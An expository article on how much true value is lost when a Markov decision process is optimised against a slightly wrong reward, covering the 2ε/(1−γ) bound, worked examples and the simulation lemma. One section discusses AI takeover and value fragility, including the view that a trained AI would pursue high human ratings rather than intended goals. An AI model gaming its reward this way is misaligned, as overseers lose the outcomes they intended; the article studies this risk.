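# How much value is lost by optimising a slightly wrong reward: uniform error bounds in Markov decision processes

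## Markov decision processes, reward error and the claim at issue

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program uses numerical rewards to learn behaviour that makes its total reward large. Its usefulness depends on how well the rewards track what its designers want, and usually they do so imperfectly. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, consider it impractical to write a reward function that captures a complex real-world task without error, and they treat the reward as a proxy, or stand-in, for the true objective. Language models are a familiar example. People need time to judge whether an answer is helpful or accurate, so OpenAI, in *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, describes training a second model, usually called a reward model, to predict human preferences and using its predictions as the objective.

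The worry about optimising proxies is known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, apply the term to cases where people push a useful metric so far that further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm. Uniform error bounds are reassuring because they cap the damage a wrong reward can do, provided the reward is nowhere wrong by more than a known amount. In the central theorem, a learned reward R̂ differs from the true reward R by at most ε for every state and action, and behaviour that is optimal for R̂ then loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in true value. A small example will define the terms in this theorem.

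### A delivery robot with three states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of choice over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

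A delivery robot starts at its depot and can take either the road or a shortcut across a field. The road always leads to the delivery round, where the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The shortcut saves battery, which is worth 1 immediately, but one time in five the robot ends up in a ditch, where it stays and earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State and action | Next state | True reward R | Learned reward R̂ | Share of time if the robot takes the road | Share of time if it takes the shortcut |
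|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot, road | round | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| depot, shortcut | round (0.8) or ditch (0.2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| round, deliver | round | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ditch, wait | ditch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

A policy specifies what to do in each state. Its value from a given starting state is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the robot follows it. On the delivery round, that sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1−0.9) = 10. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon because the discount weights add up to that many undiscounted steps, which is ten here.

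The action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The action value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the road and 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 8.2 for the shortcut, so the optimal policy π* takes the road.

Now suppose that the robot plans with the learned reward R̂, which is correct except that it sets the shortcut's battery saving at 2. Under R̂ the shortcut is worth 9.2 and the road 9, so the policy π̂ that is optimal for R̂ sends the robot across the field. The value loss, or regret, is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy used, which here is 9 − 8.2 = 0.8. Both values are calculated with the true reward, so the 9.2 is not used.

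The last two columns of the table give each policy's occupancy distribution, the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action. The share of (s, a) is (1−γ) times the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × P(the robot is in s and takes a at step t), where the factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's value is the effective horizon times the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares. For the shortcut, this gives 10 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.72 × 1) = 8.2, as before. Writing value this way separates where a policy goes from how much reward it receives there.

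### Uniform error and average error

The uniform error of R̂, or its sup-norm distance from R, is the largest absolute difference between R̂ and R over all state-action pairs. For the robot it is 1, because of the shortcut.

The average error is the expected absolute or squared difference over pairs drawn from a stated distribution, so it depends on that distribution as much as on R̂. If the engineers had tested R̂ only on logs from a robot that always takes the road, they would have measured an average error of exactly zero, because those logs contain no shortcuts. Determining what average accuracy still guarantees once the policy changes is a separate and harder problem.

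The average can hide a bad case even when the test data include it. The next table drops the time dimension and lists ten routes, each with its true worth, a proxy's estimate of it and its share of the test data.

| Route | True worth | Proxy | Absolute error | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
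| 5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 10 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.1% |

The average absolute error is 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 8, or about 0.11. The uniform error is 8, more than seventy times as large. Squaring the errors helps a little because it gives more weight to large ones. The mean squared error is about 0.074, of which route 10 accounts for 0.064. But an engineer who saw only the mean squared error would probably still be content, because 0.074 is small.

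An optimiser, however, takes the route with the highest score rather than drawing one at random from the test data. It picks route 10, whose true worth is −2, although a route worth 5 was available. Without route 10, the uniform error falls to 0.1, route 1 has the highest score, and the loss is zero.

### A single choice: why the loss is at most 2ε

The basic argument concerns a single choice from a set of options. Let u(x) be the true utility of option x and û(x) the proxy's estimate, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every x in the set. Let x* be the option with the highest true utility and x̂ the option with the highest proxy utility. Then

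u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

The first inequality holds because the proxy overrates x̂ by at most ε. The second holds because x̂ has the highest proxy score. The third holds because the proxy underrates x* by at most ε. Together, they imply that the chosen option is worth at most 2ε less than the best one.

The sum contains two errors because a wrong choice involves two options, and the proxy can undervalue the better one while overvaluing the worse one. Suppose ε = 1, option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8. If the proxy values A 1 too low and B 1 too high, both score 9, and breaking the tie in favour of B loses 2. This loss equals 2ε, so the factor of 2 in the bound cannot be reduced. If the proxy were wrong about only one of the options, B could not catch up with A.

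The argument holds however many options there are, however strange they look and however hard anyone searches. A harder search even improves the guarantee. If a weak optimiser finds an option whose proxy score is only within δ of the maximum, the same argument bounds the loss by 2ε + δ, and δ shrinks as the search improves. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Goodhart's law, and the difference comes entirely from the premise that the proxy is close everywhere.

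That premise is stronger than the proof needs, because the proof uses the error at only two options, x* and x̂. A proxy could score a disaster worth −50 at −5,000 without affecting the result, because no maximiser would choose it under either score. One of the two speakers in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about training AI systems on human judgements, notes that such errors can be harmless, but adds that this depends on the environment and on the optimiser's abilities. That is right, because errors among bad options matter if only bad options are within reach.

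A constant error is also harmless, because adding 3 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The span of the error, meaning its largest value minus its smallest, therefore limits the loss. The span is at most 2ε when the uniform error is ε.

For a sequence of decisions the same reasoning goes through, with the effective horizon as an additional factor.

### The dispute over value fragility

People outside reinforcement learning theory care about this inequality because it bears on an argument about advanced AI. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, uses "value fragility" for the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation. He traces the claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky and thinks it underlies much pessimism about AI. If the claim is true, a system far more capable than people, with values only slightly wrong,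 would produce a future that people regard as nearly worthless, so its designers would have to get its values almost exactly right.

The 2ε argument appears to contradict this. If the system's utility function is within ε of the human one, no amount of optimisation can lose more than 2ε of value.

The dialogue on human ratings opens with a passage from Yudkowsky, who holds that human raters make systematic errors and that maximising their ratings perfectly would be fatal. One speaker asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other replies that Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation", and that a reward model does no great harm if it is only a little off everywhere. But this speaker thinks human ratings are wildly wrong about many kinds of situation, and that the danger comes from those errors.

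The first speaker objects with an example from life. At the age of 20, he or she set out to maximise the number of pages read per day and drifted towards lighter and quicker books. The speaker argues that page count was a bad approximation even though no exotic new situation was involved. The example does not contradict the theorem, because page count and the worth of reading differ greatly for light books, so the uniform error was large from the start. But it does show that the label "generalization" can mislead. Large errors need not involve strange new situations, since light books had always been available and the reader had simply had no reason to pick them.

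Carlsmith's essay suggests an answer from the other side. By "slightly different" values, he means values that resemble each other and recommend similar things over a restricted range of options, not values that agree within ε on every possible outcome. He thinks extreme optimisation breaks that correlation by pushing outcomes into the tails, where the two value systems diverge. For example, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly flawed concepts of all three, might behave well over everyday choices. He considers it an open question how much optimisation it would take before its actions diverged badly from what people want. This is consistent with the 2ε argument, because a proxy's uniform error is relative to a set of options, and a more powerful optimiser has a larger set, which may include harmful options, such as route 10, that a weaker one cannot reach.

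Carlsmith is not a committed defender of fragility either. He points to value systems for which it fails. For example, an agent that maximises paperclips also satisfies the goal "make at least one paperclip". He writes that he would not be surprised if various other people's optimal futures turned out to be pretty great by his own values, and he asks for more rigorous work on when the claim holds.

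Much of the disagreement is thus about how to measure "slightly". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a toy example in which true utility is happiness x plus beauty y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness because beauty is hard to measure, maximising it drives x to about 4.25 and y to zero. Someone who began at (3, 3) would therefore fall from a utility of 6 to about 4.25.

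The proxy's error is large, even though it gets one of the two features exactly right. The error equals y, which ranges from 0 to 4.25. The guarantee holds, but it only limits the loss to 4.25 out of a possible 6.64, and the actual loss is about 2.4. Neth notes that a proxy can also include every feature but get the weights wrong, which can be a much milder mistake. If the true utility were 1.05x + 0.95y and the proxy x + y, the error would be at most about 0.21 in the feasible set, and maximising the proxy would lose at most about 0.42. These bounds depend on the limits to x and y. If the features could grow without bound, so could the error from a five per cent mistake in the weights.

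So a short distance between two descriptions of value is no evidence of the small uniform error that the reassuring theorem requires. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* treats the same difficulty formally. It models a one-time alignment technique as a guarantee that the human's and the agent's value functions are similar, and examines how strict that guarantee must be to exclude agents with catastrophic values.

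Whether training could make the learned reward close to the intended one everywhere is also disputed. The first speaker in the dialogue suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might pin down every aspect of happiness that matters, leaving only harmless variation, such as people running as software. The speaker hopes the examples would rule out harmful variations, such as copies that act out enjoyment but feel nothing. The second speaker expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness in any case, but doubts that training on ratings would make the AI pursue it, and thinks it would more likely end up pursuing high ratings.

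Pessimists have focused their case on this step. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases part of the core argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the claim that knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want outside the training context. On this view, the reward error can become large outside that context, which challenges the 2ε argument's premise that the error is small everywhere but not the reasoning that follows from it.

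The dispute leaves two questions. The first is how much value can be lost by optimising a learned reward that is close to the true one for every state and action, when each decision affects later states. The second is whether a reward learned from data can be that close everywhere, including in states that only a strong optimiser would reach.

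## How a uniform reward error turns into a bounded loss

The 2ε argument for a single choice also applies to a sequence of decisions if we treat each complete policy as one option and its value as that option's utility. We then need to bound the difference between a policy's true and learned values when the rewards differ by at most ε at each step.

From a fixed starting state, policy π has value V(π) under the true reward R and value V̂(π) under the learned reward R̂. The states, actions, transition probabilities and γ are the same in both cases. The only assumption is that |R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state s and action a.

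### One policy under two rewards

Suppose the delivery robot follows a fixed policy π. The policy determines its action in each state and the transition probabilities determine where it goes next, so the reward has no influence on its path. Every path has the same probability whether the engineers keep score with R or with R̂. They can therefore subtract one score from the other step by step:

V(π) − V̂(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

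The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the expectation is over the paths that π produces. Each difference of rewards lies between −ε and ε, so the whole expression lies within ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) of zero. This gives, for every policy,

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε/(1−γ).

For the policy that takes the shortcut, the true value is 8.2 and the learned value is 9.2, a gap of 1. The bound allows a gap of up to 10, because ε is 1 and the effective horizon is 10. The actual gap is much smaller because the robot takes the misjudged shortcut only once. The shortcut's share of the occupancy is 0.10, so the gap is 10 × 0.10 × 1 = 1.

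Textbook proofs usually reach the same inequality by recursion. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) reproduces one from Nan Jiang's 2018 lecture notes. Let D be the largest gap between the two values of π over all starting states. The first step adds at most ε to the gap. The robot is then in a state where the gap is again at most D, discounted by γ. So D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ ε/(1−γ). Jiang's version also allows for errors in the transition probabilities, which add a second term that is zero here. The recursion is easier to extend, but the sum shows more clearly that the errors that matter are those on the state-action pairs the policy visits.

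### Two policies under the true reward

The value loss compares two policies under one reward, whereas the inequality above compares one policy under two rewards. To connect them, add and subtract the learned values of both policies:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The two sides are equal because the V̂(π*) and V̂(π̂) terms cancel on the right-hand side. For each difference, the table gives the limit and the size in the robot example, where the best policy takes the road and the learned policy takes the shortcut.

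| Difference | Meaning | At most | For the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(π*) − V̂(π*) | how far R̂ underrates the best policy | ε/(1−γ) | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂) | lead of the best policy over the chosen one, as scored by R̂ | 0 | 9 − 9.2 = −0.2 |
| V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) | how far R̂ overrates the chosen policy | ε/(1−γ) | 9.2 − 8.2 = 1 |
| V(π*) − V(π̂) | value loss | 2ε/(1−γ) | 9 − 8.2 = 0.8 |

The lead is at most zero because π̂ is optimal for R̂, so π* cannot score higher than π̂ under R̂. The underrating of π* and the overrating of π̂ are each a difference between one policy's values under the true reward and under R̂, so the previous inequality limits each to ε/(1−γ). Adding the three limits gives the theorem: **V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)**.

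For the robot, the bound is 20, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is this loose because an error of 1 is as large as the whole range of the true rewards. The robot's actual loss is slightly less than the amount by which R̂ overrates the shortcut, because finding the loss means subtracting the shortcut's 0.2 lead over the road under R̂.

The argument does not depend on the starting state, so the bound holds from every state and for any random choice of starting state. The bound also does not depend on the number of states or actions. It still holds if the engineers can search only a restricted set of policies, such as those a small controller can carry out. If π* and π̂ are the best policies in that set under R and R̂, the lead under R̂ is still at most zero, and the bound limits the loss relative to the best policy in the set.

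### The bound in print

Because this result is so short, it rarely has its own paper. Lobel and Parr present the split into three differences in a subsection at the end of their main argument about transition errors. They note that similar results are common in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour or judgements of behaviour, and also refer to Jiang's notes.

The online lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) bound the loss when a model is wrong about both costs and transitions. If the transitions are exact, the bound reduces to 2ε/(1−γ). The notes credit the general result to Müller (1997). Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, trace the underlying question further back, to Fox, who replaced large decision processes with finite approximations, and to a series of papers by Whitt.

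The lecture notes also contain a weaker bound, which for reward errors alone is 2ε/(1−γ)². Singh and Yee's bound for policies based on approximate values and payoffs, proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, gives the same expression. The 2ε/(1−γ)² bound is correct, but for γ = 0.99 it is a hundred times larger than necessary.

The version closest to reward learning is in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016). In the paper's method, an expert gives each complete demonstration a single score, and the demonstrations need not be good. The method models the reward as a weighted sum of known state features. It adds up the discounted features along each demonstration and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the scores.

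Let m be the largest error in the expert's scores, and r the largest difference between those scores and the ones the regression predicts. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that the policy optimal for the learned reward loses at most 2(m + r). Their proof is the one above, using the fact that the learned score of π* is no higher than that of π̂. The bound has no factor 1/(1−γ) because m and r are errors in the discounted score of an entire trajectory, so they already include the accumulated errors of the individual steps. An error of ε per step can add up to ε/(1−γ) in such a score, and substituting this for m + r recovers the bound 2ε/(1−γ).

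Unlike the general bound, the theorem requires the expected feature totals of both π* and π̂ to be weighted averages of the totals in the scored demonstrations. Burchfiel and colleagues show that the error in the learned score can grow outside that region. If matching a policy's feature totals requires adding positive multiples of the demonstrations' totals, and those multiples sum to three, the error in its score can be 3(m + r). They therefore derive a limit on the learned reward's error from the scores instead of assuming one, but the derivation needs the reward to be linear in the features, and the limit weakens as policies move away from what the expert has judged.

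They tested the method on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, each with a reward for its terrain, using a simulated expert. With 30 random demonstrations and scores rounded to five levels, the learned policies averaged more than 0.8 of the optimal value. Rounding is one of the few kinds of human error with a known maximum, since it can shift a score by at most half the distance between levels. In another test, random noise changed each score by up to 100 per cent, and nine demonstrations were enough to reach almost 0.8 of the optimal value. A bound based on the largest error cannot explain this result, because regression partly averages out independent errors, while the bound must hold even if every error favours a worse policy.

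### Variants of the bound

Small changes to the proof adapt it to other settings.

| Setting | Loss at most | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| The error R̂ − R has a known span | span/(1−γ) | Underrating plus overrating equals 1/(1−γ) times the average error along π̂ minus the average error along π*. Two averages of one function differ by at most its span. |
| The planner finds a policy whose value under R̂ is within δ of the best | 2ε/(1−γ) + δ | The lead of π* under R̂ can now be as large as δ. |
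| The task lasts H steps, without discounting | 2εH | H errors of at most ε add up to at most εH for each policy. |
| The objective is the long-run average reward per step | 2ε | An average of errors of at most ε is at most ε for each policy. |

The averages in the first row are weighted by each policy's occupancy distribution. The span-based bound is never looser than the original, because the span is at most 2ε, and it can be much tighter. Suppose a learned reward is too high by between 0.49 and 0.51 everywhere. With γ = 0.99, the uniform error of 0.51 gives a bound of 102, while the span of 0.02 gives a bound of 2.

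Bozkurt and colleagues show that adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so a constant error causes no loss, just as in a single choice. An engineer can therefore shift R̂ by a constant until its largest positive and negative errors are equal in size. The uniform error is then half the span of the errors, and the ordinary theorem applies.

However, the constant is harmless only if it applies everywhere, including after a task has ended. If the robot collects an extra 0.5 per step only while it is working, the error rewards it for delaying the end. In the formal model, the end of a task is a state that the process never leaves and where the reward is zero. If R̂ is correct there and 0.5 too high elsewhere, the span is 0.5 rather than zero.

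Bozkurt and colleagues allow a change of scale as well. For any positive factor α and any constant β, the policy that is best for R is also best for αR + β, and every loss is α times as large. The loss under R is therefore at most 2/(α(1−γ)) times the largest difference between αR + β and R̂. The engineer may choose the α and β that give the smallest bound. If R̂ equals 2R + 1, choosing α = 2 and β = 1 makes the bound zero, so nothing is lost, even though R̂ and R may differ greatly.

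The δ in the planner's row is already a shortfall in total discounted value, so the effective horizon does not multiply it again. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the reward error accounts for a loss of at most 2. If the planner also falls 5 short of the best value under R̂, the limit rises to 7, and better planning could then lower it by more than a better reward could.

For H steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr give the corresponding bound of εH on the difference between a policy's values under the two rewards. Policies in this setting may depend on the time left as well as the state. Dividing by H and letting H grow gives the result for long-run averages, which doesn't contain the horizon because loss and error are both measured in reward per step.

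Another variant handles unbounded rewards. If a penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target, a one per cent mistake in its coefficient makes the reward error grow without limit as the distance increases. The uniform error is then infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound on the loss. Bozkurt and colleagues instead measure errors relative to a weight w(s), which is at least 1 and can be larger in extreme states.

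Suppose the reward error in state s is at most ε·w(s), and that under both π* and π̂ the expected weight grows by a factor of at most κ at each step, with γκ below 1. Starting from s, the expected error t steps later is then at most ε·κᵗ·w(s). Summing over t as before bounds the loss by 2ε·w(s)/(1−γκ). This bound is proportional to w(s), so it is looser for extreme starting states, where the weight is large.

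One of their examples is an inventory of up to 500 units. Storage costs 4 per unit per day, but the approximate model sets it at 3.8 (and also overestimates demand). The cost error is 0.2 per unit, so it reaches 100 at full stock. Yet under the policy that is optimal for the approximate model, the stock never exceeds 2 units after an initial period, where the error is at most 0.4. The uniform error is therefore set by a stock level that hardly ever occurs. Dividing by the weight they chose reduces the largest cost error from 100 to about 3.4, and their weighted bounds were substantially tighter over the stock levels that occur in practice.

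### A case that reaches the bound

The bound 2ε/(1−γ) cannot be improved in general, because a process with one state and two actions, A and B, attains it. Both actions lead back to the same state. The learned reward is 0 for each action, but the true reward is +ε for A and −ε for B, so the uniform error is exactly ε.

Under R̂ the actions are tied, so always taking B is an optimal policy. Its true value is −ε/(1−γ), while the true value of always taking A is +ε/(1−γ), so the loss is 2ε/(1−γ). Adding 0.5 to all four rewards to avoid negative values leaves this loss unchanged.

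The loss can also come arbitrarily close to the limit without a tie. If we raise the learned reward of B to η and its true reward to −ε + η, for some small η > 0, the error is still ε for both actions, but B is now the only optimal choice under R̂. The loss is then (2ε − η)/(1−γ), which approaches the limit as η goes to 0.

Lobel and Parr's example of tightness concerns the gap for a single policy. With exact transitions, it reduces to a state that always leads back to itself, with a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 1 − ε. The two values differ by exactly ε/(1−γ), so the bound on each policy's gap cannot be improved. The example does not show how large the loss can be, because there is no better policy for the agent to miss.

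The loss reaches its maximum only if R̂ is too low by ε at every step under π*, too high by ε at every step under π̂, and gives the two policies equal value. The error on the robot's shortcut occurred only once and affected only one of the two policies, so the loss was 0.8 instead of 20. In the process with actions A and B, the agent faces the same choice forever, and R̂ has the same error each time.

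### The loss as a share of what is possible

The bound 2ε/(1−γ) grows as γ approaches 1, but so does the largest possible value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that value is 1/(1−γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 2ε of it, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, for example, the bound is 2000ε and the largest possible value is 1000.

With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10 for γ = 0.9, 2 out of 100 for γ = 0.99, and 20 out of 1,000 for γ = 0.999, or two per cent in each case. Reward errors add up from step to step, as rewards do, but they do not compound. Transition errors are more harmful because they also change which states the agent visits, and the usual bound for them grows with the square of the effective horizon.

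At ε = 0.5 the share reaches 100 per cent, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, a learned reward of 0.5 everywhere is within 0.5 of every reward function with values between 0 and 1, so it satisfies the premise. But every policy is optimal for it, so it cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

### The same error in two tasks

However, the largest possible value can be a misleading basis for comparison, because the best achievable value in many tasks is far below it. Two tasks with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 illustrate this. Both have an effective horizon of 100, so the bound for each is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2.

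In the first task, a robot sorts parcels and earns between 0 and 1 at every step, depending on how well it does. Earning 1 at every step would be worth 100. If the best policy achieves 80, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward achieves at least 78, and few engineers would worry about a loss of at most 2.

The second task is to reach a goal 50 steps away. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and nothing else is rewarded. The robot's best policy is to walk straight there, which is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The learned reward is correct for reaching the goal and for walking, but it gives 0.01 for each step that the robot stands still. Standing still forever therefore has a learned value of 0.01 × 100 = 1.0.

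Under R̂, staying forever is worth 1.0 and setting off at once is worth 0.605, so the optimal policy never leaves. Waiting k steps before setting off is worth 1 − 0.395 × 0.99ᵏ, which rises with k but stays below 1.0. Even a robot one step from the goal would stay put, because going is worth 0.99 there and staying is worth 1.0.

The robot earns a true value of zero, so it loses all of the 0.605 available. The theorem still holds, since 0.605 is less than 2, but a limit of 2 is uninformative when the loss cannot exceed 0.605 anyway. The errors range from 0 to 0.01, so their span is 0.01 and the sharper form lowers the limit to 1.0, which is still above 0.605.

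Standing still is worth 100ε under R̂, so the robot sets off when ε is below 0.00605. In general, an error of (1−γ)γⁿ in the reward for standing still is enough to offset a reward of 1 that lies n steps away.

| Steps to the goal (γ = 0.99) | Value of walking there | Error per step that makes standing still equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.0090 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.0037 |
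| 200 | 0.134 | 0.0013 |

These figures assume that R̂ is wrong only about standing still. If its rewards for walking and arriving may also be too low, the theorem rules out a total loss at a distance of 50 steps only when 2ε × 100 is below 0.605, so ε must be about 0.003 or less.

Changing the discount factor does not fix the problem. A higher discount factor makes the goal worth more from the start, but it also makes an endless stream of small rewards worth more. At γ = 0.999, an error of about 0.00095 per step is enough to keep the robot from moving. A lower discount factor makes the goal worth less. At γ = 0.9, it is worth only about 0.00515 from the start, and an error of 0.00052 per step outweighs it. For this distance, the robot can withstand the largest error when γ is about 0.98, but even there the limit is roughly 0.0073 per step.

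If the robot instead had a fixed deadline of 200 steps and no discounting, the same learned reward would make it stand still for 149 steps, collect 1.49 in spurious reward, and then walk to the goal just in time. Its true loss would be zero, because a late arrival counts as much as an early one. The bound would be 2 × 0.01 × 200 = 4, four times the most the robot could lose, so a bound too large to be informative does not imply a large loss.

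Singh and Yee warn that in goal-reaching tasks with a small enough discount factor, a policy that reaches the goal and one that never does have almost equal values, so a small loss of discounted value can mean complete failure at the task. They advise choosing payoffs and discount factors carefully. Raising the reward for the goal to 100, for instance, makes walking there worth 60.5, and a loss of 2 is then about three per cent of that value. But this helps only if the reward error stays at 0.01. If the method that learned the reward makes errors in proportion to the scale of the rewards, the error also grows a hundredfold and the robot still does not move.

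The error should therefore be compared with the value at stake per step, which is (1−γ) times the difference in value between the best and worst policies. The theorem excludes the worst outcome only if 2ε is smaller than this. In the parcel task, the value at stake is 0.8 per step if the worst policy earns nothing, and 2ε = 0.02 is much smaller. In the goal task, it is only 0.00605 because one distant reward is spread over an effective horizon of 100 steps, so the theorem does not exclude the worst outcome at the same ε. Knowing that a learned reward is accurate to within 0.01 is therefore not enough to judge whether it is accurate enough for a given task.

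## Errors in the transition model: the simulation lemma

The proof in the last section relied on a policy following the same path under R and R̂. When an agent plans with a learned or simplified model of its environment, the policy's path in the model usually differs from its path in the real environment, because the model also mispredicts where actions lead.

Suppose the delivery robot has the correct rewards, but its model gives the shortcut a 0.1 probability of ending in the ditch when the true probability is 0.2. The robot values the shortcut at 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 9.1, prefers it to the road at 9, and loses 0.8, the same loss as when R̂ overrated the battery saving by 1. The model misplaces only 0.1 of the probability at a single step, but reaching the delivery round is worth 10 units of future value, so the error raises the shortcut's estimated value by 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. A reward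 error of 0.1 at the same step would have changed the estimate by 0.1.

Once the path in the model separates from the real path, every later reward can differ by the full range of the rewards, even if the model makes no further mistakes. Each step also brings a new chance of separating. A longer horizon therefore increases both the number of chances to separate and the number of rewards each separation can affect, so the bound on the value error is quadratic in the horizon. For reward errors the bound is only linear, because each error affects only the step on which it occurs.

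The simulation lemma is the standard bound on the value lost to errors in the transition model. If a model is close enough to the real process, every policy has nearly the same value in both.

### The original lemma and its purpose

Kearns and Singh (2002) needed the lemma to analyse exploration in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and must learn to act well in a reasonable number of steps. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs held only in the limit of unlimited experience. To get a guarantee from finite experience, the agent must be able to detect when its estimates are accurate enough for planning.

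The simulation lemma assumes that the model's average reward in each state and its probability for each transition are within μ of the true values. Let N be the number of states, H the number of steps that matter, G the largest total reward possible in H steps, and τ the tolerable error in value. Every policy's value in the model is then within τ of its true value if μ is of the order of (τ/(NHG))². For discounted rewards of at most 1, H must be at least log(1/(τ(1−γ)))/(1−γ), which is about 460 steps for γ = 0.99 and τ = 1.

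The square arises because the proof treats rare transitions separately. Call a transition rare if its true probability is at most √μ. A path of H steps crosses a rare transition with probability at most NH√μ, so these paths contribute at most NHG√μ to the value. Any other transition has a probability above √μ, so an absolute error of μ is a relative error of less than √μ. Over H steps, these relative errors compound to a factor of at most (1 + √μ)ᴴ. Both effects stay within the tolerated error if √μ is of the order of τ/(NHG).

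Kearns and Singh then convert the margin into a number of visits. They call a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough for its estimates to be within the margin with high probability. The required number of visits is polynomial, as they intended, but large. It grows with (NHG/τ)⁴, so halving the tolerated error takes sixteen times as many visits.

Because its model may be inaccurate outside the known states, the algorithm plans in a reduced process that keeps those states and replaces all the others with a single state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. Since real rewards are never negative in this setting, a policy's value in the real environment is at least as high as its value in the exact version of this reduced process.

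If no policy in the known part comes close to the best possible return, then some policy has a good chance of leaving the known part within H steps. The agent follows that policy and gathers data where it has too little. The algorithm therefore needs an accurate model only on a set of states it can identify, and it has a rule for what to assume outside that set.

### The modern form

Lobel and Parr note that later work by Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the condition on single probabilities with one on the whole distribution of next states. The transition error ε_T is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of all next states, taken at the state and action where this sum is largest. It lies between 0 and 2 because misplaced probability counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. Half of ε_T is the largest share of probability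 that the model misplaces for any state and action. For the robot that misjudged the ditch, ε_T is 0.2.

Let ε_R be the uniform reward error, which the last section called ε, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1 in both the real process and the model. Then, for every policy π,

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

The proof extends the recursion D ≤ ε + γD, where D is the largest gap between the two values of π over all starting states. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The remaining difference is between the expected future value in reality, which averages V over the true next states, and the one in the model, which averages V̂ over the modelled next states. We can get from one to the other in two moves:

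1. Keep the true values V but switch to the modelled probabilities. At worst, this moves a share ε_T/2 of the probability from a state worth 1/(1−γ) to a state worth nothing, so the average changes by at most ε_T/(2(1−γ)).
2. Keep the modelled probabilities but switch from V to V̂. The two differ by at most D in any state, so their averages also differ by at most D.

Both changes lie one step ahead, so γ discounts them:

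D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Solving for D gives the lemma. The middle term converts transition error into reward error: a transition error of ε_T has the same effect on the bound as a reward error of γε_T/(2(1−γ)), which is 49.5ε_T at γ = 0.99. At that discount factor, a model that misplaces half a per cent of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.01) affects the bound as much as a reward that is wrong by almost half its range.

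The three-term split of the value loss needs only a limit on each policy's gap, so it works here too. The policy that is optimal in the wrong model loses at most twice the lemma's bound:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(1−γ)².

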